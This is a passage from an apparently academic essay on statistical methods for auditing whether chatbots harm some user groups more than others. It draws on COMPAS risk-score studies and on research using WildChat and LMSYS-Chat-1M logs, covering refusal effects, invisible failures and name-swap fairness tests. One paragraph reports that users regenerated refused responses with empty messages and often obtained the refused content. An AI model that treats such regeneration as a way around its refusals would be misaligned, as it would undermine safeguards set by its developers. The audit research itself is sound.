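| Science funding | Expert's story | Income | −0.15 | 0.030 | 0.451 |
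| Satellites | Unrelated writing | Familiarity with the issue | −0.27 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Satellites | Unrelated writing | Age | −0.21 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| Satellites | Expert's story | Personal distress | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.187 |

In both experiments, only familiarity has a q-value below 0.05. Age has the same coefficient in both, which makes it a reasonable candidate for a new study but not yet a finding. An auditor could publish a similar table of contexts, including those that are not significant after correction for multiple testing.

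### How many conversations a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the two harm rates. Detecting 20% against 12% takes about 325 conversations per group. Detecting 2% against 1% takes about 2,300, even though group 1's rate is double group 0's. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 contexts, the first figure rises to about 840.

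Showing that two contexts have different gaps is harder than showing that one context has a gap. If the harm rates are 20% and 12% in one context and 16% and 12% in another, the gaps are 8 and 4 points. Detecting that difference takes about 2,500 conversations per group in each context.

These numbers rule out fine divisions of users. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no attributes, a three-way gender variable, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. Getting 325 conversations from each group would take more than 840,000 in total, even if every group were the same size. A forest can ease the problem by treating one attribute as W and including the others in X, but it may then smooth away the harm in the smallest groups.

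With small groups, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes it is unfair. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 30 scored answers. The optimist would object only if measured accuracy fell to about 55%, while the pessimist would approve only if it reached about 82%. An auditor who finds no significant gap in a small group should report the interval rather than describe the group as safe.

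### Conversations from the same user

All these calculations assume that conversations are independent, but ten conversations from one user give the auditor less information than ten from different users. If each user has m conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the required number of conversations is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 325 conversations to about 620.

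Ignoring this can make effects appear to vary when they don't. The pupils in Athey and Wager's data came from 76 schools. When they grew the forest without accounting for schools, the variance of the estimated effects was almost six times as large as when they did, and the test for variation was clearly significant. When they tested the same kind of forest on schools left out of its training data, they no longer found evidence of variation. The forest had learned the peculiarities of individual schools, and a forest could learn those of heavy users in the same way.

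Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, found a similar problem in chatbot data at the level of single turns. Schessl tested 113 associations between measurements of a turn and labels such as whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative, using 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations. When the tests treated turns as independent, 65 associations passed a Benjamini-Hochberg screen. Schessl then allowed for dependence, partly by resampling whole conversations instead of turns, and 30 of the 65 (46.2%) were no longer significant. Some of those 30 may still be real, because the stricter test has less power. On three public collections of human dialogue, the share of associations that lost significance was 0%, 0% and 5.3%.

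Schessl's conversations came from only four people, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs, so even the surviving associations may not apply to other users. An auditor measuring a harm gap should resample users and not just conversations, because each user stays in the same group across conversations. The auditor must also decide whether each user or each conversation counts equally. Athey and Wager gave every school the same weight, and giving every user in a log the same weight would stop a few heavy users from determining the result.

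### Gap, number of people harmed and severity

The order of the contexts would depend on what the ranking is for, even if the auditor knew every gap exactly. The table adds invented questions about medication to the earlier benefits and asylum questions. The severity column shows how bad one harmful answer is for a member of group 1, relative to a harmful answer about benefits.

| Context | Group 1 conversations | Gap | Extra harmful answers | Severity | Extra harm |
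|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 990 | 20 points | 198 | 5 | 990 |
| Benefits | 7,000 | 8 points | 560 | 1 | 560 |
| Medication | 500 | 4 points | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

Asylum advice has the largest gap, benefits advice has the most extra harmful answers, and medication advice does the most extra harm. A regulator investigating unequal treatment would probably start with the largest gap, and a developer with time to fix one thing might start with the most total extra harm. If some users ask many questions, the auditor should count the people affected as well as the answers. The severity weights are value judgements, so the auditor should publish them and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

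Ranking by totals puts small groups at a disadvantage. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a well-known fairness test that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the threshold for passing is 0.01, a system could give only wrong answers to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. Collecting more data from such a group could turn a pass into a fail, which gives developers a reason not to collect it. An auditor can avoid putting small groups at a disadvantage by listing the largest gaps separately from the largest totals.

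Uncertainty can change the order again. Imai suggests choosing by the lower end of a uniform confidence band, which favours effects that are both large and well measured. In the asylum example, group 0 asked only ten questions. If the harm rates were 40% and 20%, the ordinary 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 45 points, and a uniform band would be wider. Asylum advice would then fall from first place to last. It may well have the largest gap, so the auditor should list it as needing more data.

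## Evidence from criminal risk scores

The closest existing applications of these methods concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each person a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people scored in Broward County, Florida. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Critics replied that Black defendants had more prior arrests, which predict further arrests, so error rates could differ even if the tool treated similar people alike. Several researchers have since tried to resolve the dispute by comparing Black and white defendants who are otherwise similar.

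### Average gaps from matching, weighting and a forest

Khademi and Honavar (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, matched Black and white defendants in a dataset of 3,373 people. With full matching, which sorts people into small sets containing both groups, the odds that COMPAS predicted reoffending were 1.87 times as high for Black defendants. Simple nearest-neighbour matching gave a ratio of 2.08, and two versions with a caliper, which limits how far apart a pair's propensity scores may be, gave 1.29 and 1.39, neither statistically significant. Khademi and Honavar suspected that the caliper had excluded important people, but all four methods kept the same 1,893 Black defendants, and both caliper versions kept more white defendants than simple matching did. They also report that all four results would withstand a strong hidden confounder, although the two caliper results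 were not significant even without one.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) added inverse-propensity weighting and a causal forest. They defined the treatment as being Black, compared Black defendants with all other defendants, and repeated the analysis for Hispanic defendants.

| Method | Black defendants | Hispanic defendants |
|---|---|---|
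| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching with caliper | 0.124 | 0.082 |
| Mahalanobis matching with caliper | 0.176 | 0.097 |
| Causal forest | 0.124 | 0.053 |

Mahalanobis matching measures how far apart two people are across all the variables, allowing for correlations between them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe these results as risk scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants and 5% to 9% higher for Hispanic defendants, all else equal. The range for Hispanic defendants leaves out the 0.198 from nearest-neighbour matching.

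It is unclear what the percentages measure. If the outcome was the score itself, which averaged 3.58, the forest's estimate of 0.124 is about an eighth of a point, or 3.5% of the average. If the outcome was whether a person counted as high risk, the estimate is 12.4 percentage points. Elsewhere in the article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the same numbers a gap in recidivism rates. The forest's standard error of 0.016 best fits a difference in scores. With 60,789 rows, the standard error should be about 0.02 for a difference in scores but only about 0.004 for a yes-or-no outcome. The forest may therefore have found a much smaller gap than the headline suggests.

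The choice of controls is a bigger problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but their list of variables includes no prior arrests, charges or income. It includes sex, year of birth, marital status, legal and custody status, and a supervision level. If officials set that level using the COMPAS score, adjusting for it would hide part of any gap, much as adjusting for a user's second message would in a chatbot audit. Leaving out prior arrests would probably exaggerate the gap. The published results don't show which of these two opposite errors is larger.

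The forest's estimates for marriage show how much the missing variables could matter. Married people scored 0.31 lower than otherwise similar unmarried people, more than twice the difference for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai treat this as a bias too, but married people may simply have fewer prior arrests.

### An average where a search was possible

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the forest only to estimate an average. They also ran the standard test of whether a forest's predictions capture real variation. For Black defendants, the coefficient β₂ was 0.60 (standard error 0.07), which suggests that the gap varies among defendants by about 60% as much as the forest predicted. But they treated the test as a check on the forest's fit and did not report which defendants had the largest gaps. Their study, the most direct precedent for a harm-gap audit, therefore lacks the step that would give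 an auditor a reason to choose a forest.

Even the evidence of variation is uncertain. The data contain about equal numbers of scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court, so each assessment probably has three rows. Treating those rows as independent could create false variation, as ignoring which school each student attended did in Athey and Wager's data.

### Whether models amplify the gap

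Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that AI models make existing disparities worse. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, in which Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk. The ratio rose to 2.66 in the model's predictions.

However, the scores in the data are COMPAS's own outputs, so the regression was learning to imitate COMPAS. The result does not show that COMPAS amplified a bias in the arrest records behind it. The wider gap in the regression's predictions may also come just from converting probabilities into labels. Suppose 60% of people with one kind of record have high scores, and 40% of people with another kind do. A model that learns these rates perfectly and gives each person the more likely label will classify everyone with the first kind of record as high risk and nobody with the second. If 60% of Black people and 40% of other people have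 the first kind, the high-risk rates are 52% and 48% in the data but 60% and 40% in the predictions. An auditor can check for this by comparing the groups' average predicted probabilities instead of their predicted labels.

The model contributes 17% of the final disparity. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put this share at about 21%, but that figure is the increase relative to the original disparity.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe similar results from a 2023 study of US mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Weighting, matching and a causal forest all indicated that lenders approved Black applicants less often than comparable applicants, and a model trained on the lenders' decisions increased the disparity by more than 13%. Adding a fairness constraint cut the difference in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, but false positives rose by 362%. The variables that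 Cofone and Khern-am-nuai list for this study include income and loan amount but not credit history, which was also missing from the study of home loans in Washington State. They don't report any subgroups from the mortgage study's causal forest either.

### A forest with the score as the treatment

*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) used a causal forest to estimate the effect of a COMPAS score above 4 on each individual's time in jail. This is closer to differential impact than to a harm gap, because it concerns a score's effect on the person who receives it. The effect could vary by race, sex, age, charge, and counts of juvenile and prior offences. The estimated effects were roughly 70 to 90 days.

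They then used the estimates to predict average jail time under two other ways of scoring.

| Scores | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower for Black and higher for white defendants | 49.1 days | 36.9 days | 12.2 days |
| Actual scores | 53.0 days | 29.5 days | 23.5 days |
| Perfect prediction of reoffending | 65.9 days | 42.9 days | 23.0 days |

Perfect prediction is the fairest of the three by a common standard, which requires that people with high scores reoffend equally often in both groups. But it would leave the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged and lengthen jail time for both groups. An auditor who measured only the tool's errors would miss these effects on jail time.

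The estimates assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, having a high score is unrelated to how long they would have spent in jail anyway. Kasy and Abebe call this a strong assumption. It fails if some of the information behind the score, such as a history of missed court dates, would also have influenced the judge.

### Scanning for subgroups

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, searched the COMPAS data for the subgroups in which bias is strongest. Their method, the Conditional Bias Scan, uses propensity weights but no forest. It has four steps:

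1. Choose a definition of bias. To look for excess false positives, for example, the auditor keeps only people who were not rearrested and compares how often the tool rated them high risk.
2. Estimate what each member of group 1 would have received as a member of group 0. The auditor gives each member of group 0 the weight e(x)/(1 − e(x)), so that the group resembles group 1, and trains a model on the weighted data. The model then predicts an expected rate, Î, for each member of group 1.
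3. Search for the subgroup S of group 1 whose actual outcomes, I, differ most clearly from the expected rates.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times, repeat the search each time, and check whether the real data gave a higher score than nearly all the shuffled versions.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the score in step 3 is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [ Iᵢ log q − log(1 + (q − 1) Îᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over the members of S and q is the factor by which their odds exceed the expected odds. In the benefits and recipes example, group 1's benefits answers have an expected harm rate of 12% and an actual rate of 20%, so q is 1.83 and the score for the 7,000 questions is 181. Adding the recipe questions, which have no gap, lowers the score to 159, so the scan would return benefits questions alone.

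The search works on one variable at a time and repeats from many random starting points. For a variable with ten values, it scores at most 19 combinations instead of all 1,023.

Boxer and colleagues tested the scan by simulating outcomes and predictions for people with the characteristics of real COMPAS defendants, then adding a bias to a randomly chosen subgroup. They measured accuracy as the number of people in both the true and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in either. Over 100 simulated datasets, the scan was more accurate than two existing methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. GerryFair uses linear regressions to find people whose error rates differ from the overall rate, while Multiaccuracy Boost finds and corrects systematic errors among people with high or low predictions. Both came closer to the scan's accuracy when the bias affected the whole group. The comparison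 somewhat favours the scan, because the other two methods are mainly for correcting models and Boxer and colleagues had to adapt them. They did not compare the scan with a causal forest.

In the simulations, the scans that compare predictions among people with the same outcome flagged a bias even when reoffending was more common in a subgroup and the predictions correctly reflected this. A higher false positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a tool overestimates a group's risk.

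In the real data, which covered 6,172 defendants, the scan for false positives singled out Black men. Among men who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men and 19% of other men as high risk. Focusing on men adds little, because the corresponding rates for men and women together were 42% and 20%, a gap of 22 percentage points instead of 25. These are raw rates. The scan adjusts for age, charge and prior offences when it searches, but Boxer and colleagues do not report the adjusted gap. The result is highly significant, but the test checks only whether there is any gap, not whether the gap is larger for men than for women.

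The scan found an even stronger signal for age. Among people facing felony charges who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 55% of those under 25 as high risk, compared with 29% of those 25 or over. When Boxer and colleagues instead compared rearrest rates among people with similar scores, they found no significant racial bias, but they did find that COMPAS overestimated the risk of men aged 25 or over with five or fewer prior offences, relative to younger men with similar scores and records.

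### Does race cause higher scores?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race "actually causes higher risk scores". The available data are too limited to support this, even apart from the dispute over whether race can be a treatment. Their analysis adjusts for only sex, two age bands, the type of charge and three bands of prior offences, so it counts a person with one prior offence as similar to a person with five. COMPAS can use up to 137 variables, according to research that Boxer and colleagues cite. Unless race is one of the inputs, any gap left after adjustment comes from inputs that the analyst measured crudely or not at all.

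Even with more data, an analyst would have to decide how to treat prior arrests to settle the question. The causal diagram in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) treats age and sex as confounders that race does not affect, and keeps prior offences and the charge separate from them. If police arrest Black people more readily, prior arrests are a mediator, and holding them fixed removes part of the effect of race. But an analyst who leaves them out counts any real difference in past offending as bias.

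Using rearrest to measure reoffending can also hide bias in the score. Suppose 40% of the Black people and 40% of the white people with a certain score are rearrested, so the score looks equally accurate for both groups. If police catch 80% of Black reoffenders but only 50% of white ones, then 50% of the Black people and 80% of the white people actually reoffended, and the score overstates the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. The finding of no significant racial bias among people with similar scores therefore does not show that COMPAS is unbiased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite good evidence that arrests are unequal. For example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often.

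They also treat the similarity between their figure of 12% to 19% and an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention as strong evidence that biased arrests explain the COMPAS gap. This is weak evidence, because the two figures measure different things and the unit of the first is uncertain. The COMPAS studies give good reason to think that Black defendants receive higher scores than others with similar values on a few recorded variables, but this adjusted disparity does not show how much of the difference comes from policing, past offending or the design of the tool.

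### What forests and scans give an auditor

| | Causal forest | Conditional Bias Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Result | An estimated gap for every context | One subgroup, described in words |
| What it searches for | Differences in the size of the gap | The clearest evidence of a gap in one direction |
| If the gap is the same everywhere | Similar estimates everywhere | Usually most or all of the group |
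| Correction for the search | Needs separate tests | Included in the shuffling step |
| Context variables | Numbers or categories | Categories only |

The scan's result is easier to explain to a developer or a court, but it can hide where the gap is largest. Suppose the benefits and recipes log also contains the 990 asylum questions from group 1, with an actual harm rate of 40% and an expected rate of 20%. The asylum questions alone would score 104 and the benefits questions 181, but together they would score about 271. The scan would so return them as a single subgroup, even though the gap is 20 points for asylum and 8 for benefits. A forest with enough data from both groups could separate the two topics.

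Boxer and colleagues warn that the scan also needs both the propensity model and the model of expected rates to be right, whereas AIPW needs only one of them to be. Shuffling does not fully protect against a bad model, because it removes the differences in age and prior offences between the groups, so the shuffled data cannot reproduce mistakes in adjusting for those differences. A poor model could then make a subgroup's gap look significant when no gap exists.

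An auditor could run both methods on half of the users and test the contexts they suggest on the other half, which none of the COMPAS studies did.

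## Evidence from chatbot conversation logs

Researchers have used parts of the method on chatbot conversations, including propensity scores computed from the text of prompts, AIPW, matching, and standard errors that allow for repeat users. Most of their studies estimate how a chatbot's action, such as refusing a request, affected what the user did next. None uses a causal forest to audit a gap between user groups.

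The nearest use of a causal forest is in education, where *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) used the grf package to estimate how the effect of tutoring varied among students. The treatment was tutoring rather than group membership. The context variables included 50 numbers that a neural network, trained on other students' data, computed from each student's record just before the tutoring. An auditor could similarly use conversations outside the audit to train a model that summarises prompts.

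### Two public logs

Most of the research uses WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The WildChat researchers gave people free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in exchange for permission to release their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public site where people could try models from several developers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the dataset contains a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 IP addresses.

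| | WildChat-4.8M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 |
| Language | Yes | Yes |
| Country | Yes | No |
| Date and time | Yes | No |
| User identifier | Scrambled IP address | None |

An auditor could compare conversations by language in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but by country only in WildChat. The auditor also couldn't tell whether two conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from the same person.

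Even in WildChat, an IP address doesn't always identify one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded addresses with more than three countries, states or languages, or more than 161 conversations, because they probably belonged to shared networks. An auditor who applies such a filter should check how much of each group it removes, since people in some countries may share addresses more often.

### How a refusal affects the user

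The most complete application of propensity methods to these logs is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which estimated how much less likely people are to continue a conversation after a chatbot refuses their request. Simply comparing refused and answered requests is misleading because chatbots mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the answer. But chatbot output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, one request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once.

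The treatment T is 1 if the chatbot's first reply is a refusal, and the outcome Y is 1 if the user sends another message. The covariates X are an embedding of the first prompt, made up of 1,024 numbers, and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev kept only English prompts with a risk score above 0.01 and used AIPW with cross-fitting to estimate the effect on the conversations that the chatbot actually refused:

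effect = (1/n) Σ [ T·(Y − μ₀(X)) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ₀(X))·e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] / p.

Here p is the share of conversations with this model that began with a refusal, 16.32%, and μ₀(X) is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer. For one of the refused cartoon requests, that chance was 29.3%. The user left, so this conversation contributed (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632 = −1.80. The average contribution over all 36,410 conversations was −0.134, a drop of 13.4 percentage points. In a harm audit, the same formula would give the gap for group 1's mix of requests.

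Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 cases, because four of the models appeared in two pools of conversations. Thirteen cases had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the chance that the user continued.

| Model | Log | Effect of a refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
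| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

In the other six cases, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. One of these models was the original Llama-13b, which had no safety training.

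Kireyev came closer to measuring differential impact than to measuring a harm gap, but did not compare the effect of a refusal between user groups.

### What adjustment changed

Adjustment often changed the result a great deal, and not always in the same direction.

| Model | Raw difference | AIPW | AIPW after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b | −21 points | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, risky prompts | +2 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
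| Llama-2-13b-chat | −16 | −24.5 | −18.0 |
| Claude-1 | −11 | −25.1 | −12.6 |

For Koala-13b, most of the raw difference came from the kinds of prompt the model refused. The last two rows show what happens without enough overlap. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and nearly half of them had a propensity score above 0.9. The log therefore contained few answered prompts that resembled the refused ones, and the 95% interval was 23 points wide. Kireyev excluded this case from the main results and noted that the most cautious models can be the hardest to measure.

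Overlap was limited in some of the main cases too. For the three versions of GPT-4, the propensity model gave a refused prompt a higher score than an answered one about 90% of the time. The prompt's content therefore decided most refusals, and chance played a smaller part than the cartoon example suggests. Reassuringly, trimming changed none of the 13 main estimates by more than 3 points.

The embedding mattered because prompts with similar risk scores could be about very different things. Matching on the score alone paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve. For Vicuna-33b, this kind of matching gave an estimated refusal effect of −32.8 points, compared with −11.9 for AIPW. An auditor who adjusts only for a general risk score could make a similar mistake.

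The embedding may still miss things that affect both refusals and users' behaviour, such as a user's style or an attempt to trick the model. In six of the 13 main cases, a hidden confounder would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

### Repeat users and different pools

GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to show the opposite effect, with users 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev treated the conversations as independent, the 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 10.3 points. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large and widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2 points.

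An increase of that size means the 29,936 conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones (29,936 / 6.55²). The pool had 10,130 users, or about three conversations per user. If every user had contributed exactly three, the standard error could have grown by a factor of at most 1.7, so a few heavy users probably had a large influence on the estimate.

Kireyev also looked at what people did after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request. They sent an empty message 41% of the time, which made the model generate another response and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated the request or pressed harder. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the effect fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3.

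In WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 points in a pool of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a pool selected for risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users. That is plausible, but the two intervals overlap, and a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07 if the pools are independent. The prompts in the two pools also differed, so even a significant difference would not show that the users caused it.

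### Users' reactions as a measure of harm

Continued use is a poor substitute for a harm score, because people often accept bad answers. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model flagged a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In many of these, the user wrote only once. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no visible sign. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the prompts to four newer models, the failure rate fell substantially, but most of the remaining failures would still have been invisible.

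An audit based on complaints could even reverse the gap between groups. Suppose the chatbot fails both groups 10% of the time, but group 1 complains about one failure in ten and group 0 about one in five. The complaint rates would be 1% for group 1 and 2% for group 0, so group 1 would appear to get better service.

Other studies of users' reactions show what researchers can adjust for in a log. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 replies to chatbot answers in WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic and purpose of the opening request, the position in the conversation, the length of the answer and the chatbot model. They allowed for several replies coming from the same conversation, but not for several conversations coming from the same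 user. Given Kireyev's result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an auditor should not assume that this is enough.

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, used matching to compare chatbot questions that invite the user to explore a subject with more routine ones. They paired questions from the same model family and broad topic, choosing the closest match on features such as the length of the user's earlier messages. After an exploratory question, users were 2.0 points more likely to ask a question of their own in WildChat, but 3.5 points less likely in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers call these results adjusted associations because the matched conversations may still differ in other ways.

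### Delusion-related language

Researchers have also used propensity scores to study whether chatbots reinforce delusions. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) compared a treatment group of people who had often posted in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. The researchers did not have these people's chatbot conversations, so they simulated conversations. They gave a language model five of a person's posts, had it imitate that person, and let it talk to another model for 34 turns. A classifier then scored each of the simulated person's messages from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

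The propensity model used the number of posts, 74 measures of word use, and an embedding of the posts. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted people into seven strata with similar propensity scores and dropped one stratum. The average difference between the groups across more than 450 variables fell from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations. This is a clear improvement, but the average can hide large differences in a few important variables. The researchers write that the dropped stratum had too few control users, but their totals imply that it contained 9,138 control users and nobody from the treatment group.

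The table gives the average change in the score per turn.

| Chatbot | Treatment, matched | Control, matched | Treatment, unmatched | Control, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.001 | −0.008 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | +0.014 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | +0.004 | −0.010 |

With matching, the score rose in the treatment group and fell in the control group for all three chatbots. Without matching, the treatment group's score did not rise for GPT-5 and rose much less for Qwen-8B. This difference is hard to explain because, based on the reported numbers, matching seems to have removed only control users, which should not affect the treatment group's trend.

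The design also cannot show that talking to a chatbot caused the rise, because both groups talked to one. The matching only makes two kinds of people more comparable. Isolating the chatbot's effect would require a comparison with similar conversations that don't involve a chatbot. A second experiment gives better evidence that the chatbot's replies matter. When the researchers told the chatbot the current score, the score fell over the conversation instead of rising, by 0.019 per turn for GPT-5. But a language model still played the person, and it may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a human would.

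Shimgekar and colleagues call their conversations "controlled stress tests" and make no clinical claims. They acknowledge that the simulation may have produced some of the trend, and that matching cannot remove every difference in the topics people prefer. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to supporting a causal claim. It used the same kind of matching on social media posts by real people, with AI companion use as the treatment. However, people who choose a companion may differ from others in ways their posts don't reveal.

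### Changing only the user's name

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a large 2024 study of what the company called first-person fairness, or fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The researchers avoided the problem of finding comparable users by giving ChatGPT the same request with different user names that Americans commonly associate with a particular gender, race or ethnicity. The study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six language models.

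To protect users' privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o read the conversations and judge whether the answers to users with different names differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. Its judgements about gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower for race and ethnicity. The overall quality of the answers did not depend on the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks, with story writing the highest of these.

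Rates this low are difficult to study in an ordinary log. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% would take about 23,500 conversations per group, before correcting for repeat users or multiple tests. Causal forests are designed to find this kind of variation between tasks, though OpenAI found it by comparing tasks it had defined in advance.

OpenAI notes that many people never share their names, and that other information about them probably affects the answers too. Later research has looked at some of this information. Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, for example, looked at earlier conversations. OpenAI's study was mainly in English and covered only two genders and four racial and ethnic groups.

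### Comparisons by language and country

Newer studies have compared languages and countries, but none appears to have used conversation logs to estimate how much harm differs between them after adjusting for what people asked. No study appears to have done this for dialects either.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested several models on the same 20 advice questions, modelled on WildChat prompts, in different languages. An AI judge rated every model's answers best in English. This is good evidence that the language of a question can affect the quality of the answer. But the questions came from English prompts, so they may not represent what speakers of other languages need, and 20 questions are too few to show where the gap is largest.

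*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* compares how WildChat users in different countries use the chatbot, but not how well it serves them. The comparison does not adjust for possible differences in the samples' sources, dates and users.

Many researchers avoid the problem by using only English conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) limited its analysis to 14,727 English prompts from WildChat so that differences in language and culture wouldn't confound the results. Kireyev and Potts and Sudhof also kept to English, while Biswas and Lin's WildChat sample included only English conversations from the United States. This is sensible for studying refusals or failures in general, but it removes the groups that an audit of language gaps needs to compare.

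An audit by country would be easier to start. Kireyev released refusal labels, risk scores and embeddings for about 210,000 WildChat entries, with keys that link them to the original conversations and so to users' countries. An auditor could use country as the treatment and refusal as the outcome, and grow a causal forest on the embedding, risk score, model version and date. The data are all in English, and a person would have to judge which refusals were unjustified. A gap in refusal rates between countries would not prove that the chatbot responded to the user's country, because the gap could come from differences in wording that the embedding does not capture.

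## Unmeasured confounders in deployment logs

An auditor who compares countries in WildChat could adjust for every field in the log and still compare unlike users, because prompts omit much of what makes a request risky.

### What logs leave out

Some hidden variables change whether an answer is harmful without changing the answer, as in the earlier example of the benefits rule with an exception for carers. Others change the input or which model receives it. The table gives a hypothetical causal path for each.

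| Hidden variable | Why it might differ between groups | How it could affect harm |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the real problem | Group 1 has more disputed claims | Standard advice is more often wrong for disputed claims |
| Intent | More members of group 1 are nurses asking about dangerous doses | Refusing a nurse is unjustified, but refusing someone else may be right |
| Expertise | More members of group 0 know the rules | They include the facts the assistant needs |
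| Access to other help | Members of group 0 take hard cases to an adviser | Group 1's hard cases go to the assistant instead |
| Account memory | Members of group 0 have used the assistant for longer | Stored facts make the answers fit the user better |
| Paid tier | Fewer members of group 1 pay | The free tier uses a weaker model |
| Hidden routing | Group 1 uses the assistant at busier times | The developer sends some requests to a smaller model at those times |

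A developer could probably recover the last three from its own records, even if a public log omits them, but it would usually have to ask users about the first four.

The auditor shouldn't necessarily hold all of these fixed. If members of group 1 pay less often because they have less money, the paid tier is a mediator. Holding it fixed shows whether the assistant serves users on the same tier equally, while leaving it out shows what service each group actually gets. Memory is harder to classify because it may contain the user's name or ethnicity, and so carry the signal the auditor wants to study. Fresh and Shin (2026) add in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that, because of memory and system updates, people who seem to use the same system can really be using different ones.

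### How hidden complexity can create the whole gap

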